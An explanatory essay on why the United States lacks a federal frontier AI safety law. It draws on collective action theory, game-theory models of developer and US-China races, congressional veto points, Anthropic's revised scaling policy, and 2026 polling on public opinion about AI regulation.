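# Collective action and divided opinion in the regulation of frontier AI

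## Collective action, public opinion and the making of rules

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the systems built on them. Large majorities of Americans want rules for it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 91% of adults said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% would make developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. Yet as of early December 2026, the United States has no federal law on frontier AI safety. Members of Congress have written many bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious ones in *The strongest AI bills yet*, and Congress has passed none of them.

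For now, the country has a promise from six companies. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the owner of xAI) signed a White House accord on audits and internal controls. President Donald Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

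Americans may disagree too much about the dangers of frontier AI to settle on a law. Or they may agree on what they want but fail to get it because each waits for someone else to act. Economists and political scientists developed this second explanation long before anyone applied it to AI.

### Collective action problems and public goods

In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if all acted together, but each has a reason not to act alone. Suppose ten households share a private lane. Plowing it costs $500 a winter, and a clear lane is worth $100 to each household. If all ten chip in $50, each comes out $50 ahead. A household that keeps its money while the other nine cover the bill comes out $100 ahead, and one that pays the whole bill ends up $400 behind. So unless a household believes that its own $50 decides whether the plow comes, it is better off keeping the money. If enough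 of them reason this way, the lane stays unplowed and every household misses out on the $50 gain.

Free riding means taking a benefit without contributing to it. It is hard to prevent when the benefit is a public good, which can't easily be withheld from people who didn't contribute and which one person can use without leaving less for others. Clean air is the textbook example, and a lower risk of AI catastrophe would also be a public good. If safety rules prevented an AI-run attack on hospital computers, they would protect people who campaigned for the rules, people who never thought about them, and firms that lobbied against them.

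Neighbors who share a lane often get it plowed because they are few, can see who paid, and will meet again next winter. Larger groups usually need something like a homeowners' association with the power to bill every household. Regulation plays that role for an industry. But setting up the association is also a public good, so a law that would solve one collective action problem can fail to pass because of another.

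The definition requires that everyone would gain from cooperating. A person who thinks the dangers of AI are small sees drawbacks in joint restraint and little to gain from it, so for that person there is no collective action problem to solve. The theory explains how people who share a goal can fail to reach it, but it cannot be used to judge whether the goal is a good one.

### Where the problem arises

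The collective action problem arises in four places in frontier AI, the first of which is between companies. A developer that spends extra months testing a model bears the cost of the delay and may lose customers to rivals, while everyone benefits from the added safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this commercial race to the bottom "very real". Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also describes an opposing pressure. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits choose it for that reason and tell the firms they turned down, which then become interested in the practice themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees about the race to the bottom but points out that Amodei's company is winning it, and questions whether the industry should police itself at all.

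House Speaker Mike Johnson has taken the opposite view. In September 2026 he said that companies wanting to slow down should do so without the government telling them to, as reported in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). That is sound advice if a firm can slow down without losing ground to competitors. If it can't, the firm would bear the whole burden of a slowdown that also benefits others.

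Countries face the same difficulty, but no association above them can make each one contribute. Johnson objected that a moratorium would lose America its edge over China. In AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), Amodei, who is far more worried about the technology, likewise rejects an American pause unless it is part of a global one that includes China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but thought it worth trying.

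Citizens face a less visible collective action problem. One voter's letter to Congress will almost never decide whether a law passes, and the voter gets the law's protection either way, so most people don't write. A company with billions of dollars at stake has a strong reason to hire lobbyists. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman from Kentucky, complained that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund politicians through political action committees. He doubts that Congress will ever "bite the hand that feeds it", according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Polls are a weak guide to how much effort people will put into influencing a law, because answering a pollster takes so little.

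Collective action problems also arise among groups that all favor regulation, though bargaining is a bigger worry here than free riding. Each group prefers some law to none, but it also prefers its own version and may hold out for it until the chance to pass any law has gone. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, argues that quarrels between people who fear catastrophe and people who worry about present harms have often stalled regulation and ceded influence to those who want faster development. Her main example is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict frontier AI bill, S.B. 1047, in 2024 and a year later signed a milder one, S.B. 53, that drew support from both groups. The example only partly fits her argument, because industry also strongly opposed the first bill, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

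### The alarmed and the dismissive

People who argue publicly about AI risk tend to fall into two camps. Those in the alarmed camp, whom critics call alarmists or doomers, think frontier AI could soon cause a catastrophe and want strict rules. Their main reason is that companies are racing to build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to understand or control such systems reliably. Tran names the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Daniel Kokotajlo as leading voices and says this camp typically asks for licenses for frontier models, compulsory audits before release and an international body to coordinate standards. Some go further, such as Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability.

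"Dismissers", as their critics call them, think such dangers are exaggerated and see little need for rules aimed at them. Their main reason is that restraint has clear drawbacks, while the catastrophe is speculative. They argue that slower development would delay medical advances, reduce growth and perhaps give China the lead, and that existing law already covers much real misuse. Trump wrote in September that the government already has great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Around the same time, he called the issue a "hoax", Roll Call reported. Johnson said, more mildly, that talk of AI wiping out humanity was overstated.

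Much of the disagreement is about whether the first serious mistakes with AI will be small enough to learn from. Countries have regulated most technologies by waiting for harm to appear and then legislating. That approach can work for AI if the early mistakes are small, but it fails if one of them is irreversible.

How likely a catastrophe is and whether the law should bind AI companies are separate questions, and people combine their answers in every way, so dividing them into two camps is too simple. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, and doubt predictions of apocalypse. Tran puts them in a group of skeptics who still want a good deal of regulation, such as wider consumer protection, audits of hiring software for bias, and antitrust action against the largest firms. Senator Thom Tillis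 of North Carolina, a Republican, rejected Trump's word "hoax" but wanted regulation to start with the industry. Amodei asks Congress for legal limits on the speed of AI development, but in the same essay calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

In *The End of the AI Binary*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) makes a general case against the two-camp picture. He argues that one can want AI to spread quickly and still want to keep the most powerful hacking tools off the open market until hospitals and water systems can defend themselves. He wrote in May 2026, shortly after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. Even a White House committed to deregulation was then considering a review of such models before release. But Frazier declared the old division over too early, since the June order that followed was voluntary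 and by September the president was posting about a hoax.

Most people's worries don't lie along the line. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about as many Americans want the government to protect the workforce as want it to keep AI under human control. It quotes a Minnesota truck driver who pictures self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night, and notes that data centers became an issue in major election races. Other people think first of children who use chatbots. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, more respondents feared people using AI to do harm than feared AI agents acting on their own. The truck driver may well want guardrails, and a pollster would count him among the 91%, but he wouldn't necessarily call his senator about a bill on catastrophic risk.

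### How a bill becomes law

Public opinion becomes federal law only through Congress, which consists of the House of Representatives, with 435 members, and the Senate, with 100. After a member introduces a bill, it goes to a committee, which can amend it, approve it or take no action. If the committee approves it, the majority party's leaders largely decide whether the whole chamber votes. Both chambers pass bills by simple majority, but most bills in the Senate first need 60 votes to end debate, so 41 senators can block one. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. A veto stands unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override it. If every member votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives can sustain a veto.

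Political scientists call each stage at which someone can stop a proposal a veto point. For AI bills in 2026, the main obstacles came after the committee stage. Eleven AI bills got through committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). House Speaker Johnson, who has great influence over what comes to the floor, thought companies could regulate themselves. In the Senate, the second-ranking Republican, John Barrasso, did not expect AI legislation to reach a vote. The president, who could veto any bill that passed Congress, also opposed federal AI legislation.

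Sponsors also have limited time, because a bill that hasn't passed by the end of a two-year Congress lapses and they have to start again. Newsweek reports that a new Congress convenes in January 2027 with Democratic majorities in both chambers. That changes who runs the committees and schedules the votes, but the 60-vote threshold and the president's veto remain.

### The status quo and preemption

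The status quo is the set of rules that stay in force if no new decision is made. It has an advantage in any system with many veto points, because a new rule must pass every one of them and opponents can block it at any point. Opponents can also succeed by delaying a decision, without persuading the public. The advantage is unusually large with AI because the models keep changing, so after a year without a decision, the same rules apply to much more capable systems.

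The rules for frontier AI include general criminal and liability law, the companies' voluntary promises and a growing number of state laws. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophic harm, and Illinois has approved a bill that also requires outside evaluations. Whether such state laws remain in force depends partly on preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states go further, or it can set a standard that states may not add to. It can also bar state rules without putting any federal rule in their place.

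Companies understandably complain about having to comply with many different state laws. A single national standard would solve that problem, but a weak one could override stronger state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes preemption on those terms. A frontier AI bill from the House would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, and Roll Call noted that this provision lost the bill support among safety advocates who might otherwise have backed it. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe leave stronger state laws in place.

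A stalled Congress doesn't always help the side that wants fewer rules, because states can keep passing AI laws unless federal law preempts them. In 2025 Congress considered but dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and the states went on legislating, according to CSIS. A federal law overriding state laws such as California's would need a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature.

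## Why companies and countries hesitate to restrain themselves first

Without a federal standard, each company largely decides for itself how much testing a new model needs. A sensible decision depends on what the company expects its rivals to do. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, offers a simple way to work out when restraint is worthwhile.

### Two developers

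Suppose two developers can each either be careful, testing for months before a release, or go fast. The payoffs are in arbitrary units and cover everything a developer cares about, from profit to the risk of disaster. If both are careful, each gets 4. If both go fast, each gets 2. If only one is careful, it loses its customers and gets 0. The table shows two versions of the game, which differ only in what a developer gets by going fast alone.

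| One developer's payoff | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 0 |
| Fast, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |
| Fast, in a stag hunt | 3 | 2 |

If a developer gets 5 by going fast alone, it always does better by going fast. It gets 5 instead of 4 when its rival is careful, and 2 instead of 0 when its rival goes fast. So both developers go fast and get 2 each, although both could have had 4 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better by informing on the other. Trust doesn't solve this, because even a developer that is certain its rival will be careful gains by going fast.

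Going fast alone might bring only 3 if, for example, customers shunned a rushed product or the developer had to pay for accidents. Each developer then does best by being careful if the other is careful. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will chase hares instead if they expect the others to. If a developer thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, being careful brings 4p on average, and going fast brings 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Being careful is better only if p is above 2/3, so two developers who would both rather be careful will race if each thinks the other is only 60% likely to be careful.

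Restraint is harder for a company with more rivals. Six companies signed the White House accord, so each has five rivals among the signatories. If a company benefits from being careful only when all five rivals are careful too, and it thinks each has an independent 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all five will be careful is 59%.

A law can change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine above 1 for going fast lowers the payoff for going fast alone to less than 4, which turns the game into a stag hunt. A fine above 2 makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. Between those values, the larger the fine, the less developers need to trust each other. At 1.5, care is worthwhile if p is above one half. These figures assume that the regulator catches every offender. If it catches one in four, the fines have to be four times as large.

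Developers in a prisoner's dilemma have good reason to want such a law. A fine above 2 deters both from racing, which raises each developer's payoff from 2 to 4, and neither ever pays the fine. So a company that races while lobbying for rules against racing isn't necessarily hypocritical, though it may also want rules that favor it over its rivals.

It is hard to tell from executives' statements which game they are in. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both wanted to slow down, and Karpf notes that Elon Musk also responded favorably. But in both games a developer does better if its rival is careful, so all three men would have a reason to recommend care to the others even if they planned to go fast themselves.

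### A race with several teams

Developers can also cut some corners without cutting all of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. With probability s, the winner's AI works and the winner gets 1. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster and everyone gets 0. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is low, cutting corners affects who wins more than capability does.

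Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In one case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. With n teams, each wins with probability 1/n. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the expected gain is εse/µ. Lowering safety also adds a chance ε of disaster in the cases that the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), and if µ is at least en, every team takes full precautions.

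The chance of disaster is 1 − s. When µ and e are both 1, this chance is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity, e, lowers it to zero with two teams and 60% with five.

The race becomes more dangerous when every team knows how capable the others are, because the leader can then take precautions only to the extent that it is ahead of the runner-up. With two teams and the same values of µ and e, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. Frontier AI is probably closer to this case, since developers publish their models' test scores. Adding teams usually increases the danger too. But if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, more teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams neglect precautions and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

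These percentages come from a simple model and aren't forecasts. In the model, there is one finish line, precautions always slow a team down, and no customer, court or government can punish the winner for recklessness. The model is useful for showing whether the danger rises or falls when enmity or the number of teams changes.

### Why cooperation may be easier than that

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that simple game-theory models can make cooperation look harder than it is. They write a careful developer's payoff as *a* if its rival is careful and *b* if it isn't, and a fast developer's payoff as *c* and *d* in the same two cases. If *p* is the probability the developer assigns to its rival being careful, then being careful is rational if *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.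 This gives five ways to encourage care: increasing trust (*p*), increasing the reward when both are careful (*a*), reducing the loss from being careful alone (*b*), and making it less rewarding to go fast, either alone (*c*) or alongside a fast rival (*d*).

Ordinary institutions already do some of this. Customers who pay more for safe products raise a and b, and fines and liability lower c and d. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause.

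Developers also deal with each other repeatedly, so a company that takes advantage of its rivals' care today can expect them to retaliate. This may make a repeated prisoner's dilemma work more like a stag hunt, which is easier to solve. Any change that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, as would some changes too weak to solve a prisoner's dilemma.

This argument was stronger in 2019 than it is now. Askell and colleagues themselves warn that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game companies play only once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI has been advancing at drastic speed since about the summer. Retaliation also depends on knowing who cheated, which is hard while companies have no agreed standard for careful testing.

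Self-regulation seems to work better with a government behind it. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program has a weaker reputation than the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. Askell and colleagues suggest the institute benefits from its agreement with a federal regulator, which can monitor the institute's program and impose sanctions. The White House accord has no announced means of enforcement, so it looks more like Responsible Care.

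Askell and colleagues also want developers to be more open, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, information adds to the danger. The two positions are partly compatible, because the harmful information in the race model is about capability, and a company can show rivals how it tests its models without showing how close it is to overtaking them. In practice, the two kinds of information won't be fully separate, because a test for dangerous abilities also reveals what a model can do.

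### A safety policy that depends on rivals

Anthropic has tied part of its restraint to what its competitors do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The original version had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Neither promise depended on what rivals did. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

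In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

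The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also contains three promises that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
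- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

Matching careful competitors is a sensible strategy in a stag hunt, and it gives rivals a reason to show that they are careful too. But Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race if at least one competitor is careless. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing, and Armstrong and colleagues find that leaders take the most risk in close races. Anthropic also judges the evidence about its rivals itself.

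In the two-developer game, a developer that is careful alone hurts only itself, but Anthropic thinks its pause could leave the whole world less safe. That belief is convenient for a company that wants to keep developing AI, and outsiders can't easily check it. In the race model, removing a team usually lowers the danger. But all the teams in that model have the same motives, so it can't show what would happen if an unusually careful team dropped out.

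### The argument from China

Countries face the same choice as companies, but nobody can fine them. In September 2026 a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that America was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

Amodei had made a fuller argument in January, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He wrote that if companies in democracies slowed down, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going", and that he saw no way to persuade them to stop without a means of enforcement. Eight months later he asked the industry to slow down anyway. The two positions are consistent if America has a comfortable lead. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, he said that a country two years ahead could spend six months of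 its lead on safety. In an even race, it would have to fear both an unsafe Chinese system and Chinese domination.

In the two-player game, the argument amounts to setting p at zero. If China goes fast whatever America does, America gets 2 by going fast and 0 by being careful. The logic is sound, so critics have to dispute the value of p or the payoffs.

People disagree about whether China would go fast in all circumstances. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that senior Chinese advisers rejected American calls to slow down at a Hong Kong forum on 2 December. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI. His statement is evidence for Trump's side. But Gao was rejecting a general slowdown, and he favored regulation to make AI systems trustworthy. A government that took his advice might still agree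 to common testing rules. Fears of catastrophe have also put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting planned for September between Trump and President Xi Jinping, according to Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

China's pace may also depend on America's. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) summarizes an analysis that closely links the two. If Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models, a slower American frontier would slow both countries, and America would lose less of its lead through restraint than Trump fears. How much it would lose also depends on the kind of rule and the size of the lead. Required testing that takes three months would use up a small part of a two-year lead but most of a four-month lead. House Speaker Johnson objected to a moratorium, and his objection has much less force against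 a duty to report accidents.

Other critics question what winning the race would achieve. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh these, he sees no reason to assume that Americans would still control it. Chinese experts make a related point in Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the state-run Global Times. They argue that winning the race would not protect anyone from dangers that all countries share.

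A disaster caused by a Chinese AI model would hurt Americans too, so America has good reason to want China to be careful. But this shared danger doesn't by itself show that America should be careful alone. The case for that depends on how much a second racer adds to the danger, and so on whether competition leads China to take fewer safety precautions. In the race model it does, which gives America some reason to slow down even if China promises nothing in return. People who expect a Chinese lead to be very harmful will still find that reason too weak.

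Trying to stay ahead can also make an agreement harder to reach. Amodei told ChinaTalk that export controls ease the conflict between leading and being careful, because a country can keep its lead by holding its rival back instead of speeding up. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who see both the American call for a slowdown and the refusal of one as attempts to contain China. Controls may give more time for safety while reducing the trust that a joint slowdown would need.

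### Agreements abroad and votes at home

Even if both governments wanted to be careful together, each would need to believe that the other could keep its word. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international bargaining as a two-level game, in which negotiators reach a deal abroad and each must then get it ratified at home. Ratification can be a formal vote or the consent of an army, a ministry or the unions, so dictatorships face the problem too. The agreements a country would ratify make up its win-set, and a deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but each was rejected in London or Buenos Aires.

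Suppose American and Chinese negotiators are discussing how many times a year each side may inspect the other's largest data centers. China would accept up to eight inspections and the US Senate would ratify four or more, so the negotiators could agree on any number from four to eight. If enough senators to block a deal insist on at least seven, only seven and eight remain, and if they insist on nine, no deal is possible. Talks are more likely to fail when a country's win-set, the set of deals that can win approval at home, is smaller.

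Resistance at home can also help a negotiator get better terms. An American who wants many inspections can truthfully tell the Chinese that the Senate would reject a treaty with only six. Putnam gives the example of the Panama Canal negotiations in the 1970s, when the Secretary of State warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators. The tactic works only while the other side can still make concessions.

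The number 67 comes from the Constitution, which requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a treaty on AI would need support from both. Disagreement over its terms could also defeat it more easily than an ordinary bill. If 34 alarmed senators reject any treaty with fewer than seven inspections, and 34 dismissive senators reject any that lets Chinese inspectors in more than five times, no number can get 67 votes, even though every senator would accept some treaty. Five inspections could still get 66 votes, from the dismissive senators and the other 32, which is easily enough for an ordinary bill. Presidents make many international agreements without a two-thirds vote, either with ordinary legislation or on their own authority alone, but a later president can often abandon the second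 kind.

A government can break its promise by choice, or it can fail to deliver because ratification fails, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. Fear of either can prevent a deal. China might believe that an American president sincerely wanted an AI treaty and still hesitate to restrain itself first, in case the Senate rejected it.

Putnam begins by assuming a negotiator who has no preferences of his own and wants only a deal that his country will accept. But Trump has preferences of his own, and at the United Nations in September he dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says*. While he holds that view, a treaty to control AI would fail long before it reached the Senate.

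Division at home can sometimes make an international deal easier to reach. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national output, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and President Jimmy Carter pledged to lift controls on American oil prices. Putnam found that a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding but couldn't get it adopted alone. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt "let himself be pushed" into a stimulus he privately favored. American and Chinese officials who want limits on frontier AI could make similar use of an offer from the other country.

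## What people think about regulating AI, and where they disagree

Senators deciding how to vote on an AI law or treaty can find a poll to support either choice. Supporters of stricter rules can point to the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, in which 86% backed independent safety standards. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Politico's pollsters found Americans split that same month on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind other countries, to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. The two questions measure different things, so many people probably support safety standards but oppose slowing down if it could mean falling behind.

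### Four things a poll can measure

Most headlines about polls report direction (which side people take). Polls can also measure intensity (how strongly people feel), salience (how much the issue matters to them relative to others) and willingness to accept trade-offs, such as a smaller lead over China.

A poll can accurately measure how many people favor a law without measuring how firmly they hold that view or whether it affects their vote. Suppose 80 of every 100 voters favor a law that requires safety testing, and 20 oppose it. If 30 of the supporters would change their minds on hearing that the law might cause America to lose its lead in AI, the public would then be evenly split. And if the law would decide the votes of only four supporters and four opponents in a Senate race, a senator gains nothing at the next election by siding with the majority.

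### Direction and intensity

*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, describes a survey of 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026. Of those surveyed, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 26% said "about the right amount" and 8% said "too much". Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) said too little. So did 43% of the small group who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, so the wish for more regulation isn't confined to people who dislike the technology.

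The figure for independents is uncertain. The survey included only 115 of them, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so the margin of error is about 12 points. When the center later changed how it sorted respondents into parties, the figure for independents from the same spring answers became 61%. The center repeated the question in June and July, and 68% of 1,320 adults answered "too little", including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. The overall rise of about three points is too small to distinguish from chance.

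In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, conducted over six days ending on 5 October, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). Of all the voters polled, 57% thought the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough or at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress. A third of Republicans said this of the administration, according to a Taiwanese report on the poll, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

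The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats said it was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. This question is weaker evidence of support for a law, since a person can dislike the pace of AI and still distrust any government attempt to control it.

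People also feel fairly strongly about regulation. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of adults called guardrails very important and another 17% somewhat important. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May, in which 40% called AI regulation extremely urgent and 37% very urgent. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) is a harder test of strong support because respondents could choose a middle position. Of 2,840 registered voters, 57% wanted the government to regulate AI significantly, 34% wanted some regulation and 9% wanted very little. Most polls would count someone who wants "some" regulation as a supporter, though that person may well oppose requiring a license for every frontier model.

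The level of fear that polls find about AI catastrophe depends especially on the answers they offer. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results of the Politico poll, which Public First conducted online among 2,064 adults on 13–15 September. It found that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. The share was 70% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among Trump voters. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 73% were at least somewhat concerned. In a poll for the magazine The Argument, however, only 27% of voters called extinction likely. A person who puts the chance at 10% could be concerned and call the risk moderate, but wouldn't call extinction likely.

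### Salience

The Argument's pollsters also asked 3,008 registered voters, between 29 May and 3 June 2026, to name their two most important issues. Only 6% named AI, according to Jain in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Only about 2% thought extinction likely and named AI, while about 4% named AI without thinking extinction likely. So most voters who prioritise AI probably have another worry in mind, such as jobs.

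"Don't care" in Jain's title is too harsh. People also have to pay rent and doctors' bills, and they may doubt that their vote would affect what AI companies do. 商傳媒 reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading voice of the alarmed camp, thinks AI is not most Americans' top concern and shouldn't be. But politicians face less pressure over an issue when voters give it low priority, whatever the reason.

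In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, more than the 74% who named foreign competition or the 60% who named illegal immigration. But this doesn't show that AI is a high priority for voters. The shares add up to far more than 100%, so voters weren't choosing between the threats, and they could call AI a threat without ranking it above the cost of living. The 6% figure may be out of date, because it comes from before September, when several AI executives called for a slowdown, and the importance people give an issue can change much faster than their position on it.

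### When a question names a price

The public's apparent view of the AI race with China depends heavily on which downside the question emphasizes. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that asked registered voters to choose between careful development that manages risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. But when Politico asked Americans whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, they were split.

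Both questions mention foreign competition, but a voter answering Fox's question could choose care and still hope that America stays ahead, whereas Politico's question made falling behind part of the choice to slow down. The comparison is imperfect because the polls were nine months apart and Fox surveyed only registered voters. Still, the 80% majority seems to include many people who want caution only if it doesn't mean falling behind foreign competitors.

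In another poll, conducted in April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. More Republicans favored the rules than opposed them. These results may differ from Politico's because Change Research asked about rules, which sound like protection, while Politico asked about slowing down, which sounds like a sacrifice.

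Many people may not see slower development as a drawback. Only 9% opposed independent standards in Quinnipiac's poll, even though the question included the words "even if it slows down AI development". If most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, a delay would appeal to them. They would be more reluctant to lose America's lead. In the same poll of 1,202 adults, 81% put safety ahead of innovation and 69% agreed that staying ahead of China is important. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that the results don't show which of these goals people would give up for the other.

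Support for halting development also depends on which alternatives pollsters offer. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose stopping work on powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose slowing down. Politico's pollsters asked people to choose between pausing because AI is already "good enough" and continuing to build because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Pausing won by 48% to 31%, but some of those 48% would presumably have chosen slowing down if that had been an option. Advocates of a pause can therefore cite 48% support and opponents 30% without misreporting either poll.

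### Polls by advocacy groups

Groups that want stricter rules commission many of the polls on AI, and the wording of their questions can favor regulation. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) says its mission is to educate people about the urgent need for oversight to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence. In AIPI's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, 81% of likely voters in ten closely contested House districts preferred "regulatory guardrails" and 8% preferred no regulation. The result was almost identical in eight states with competitive Senate races. The word "guardrails" makes regulation sound like a basic safety measure, and few opponents of a new AI law would choose "no regulation" because they expect existing law to continue.

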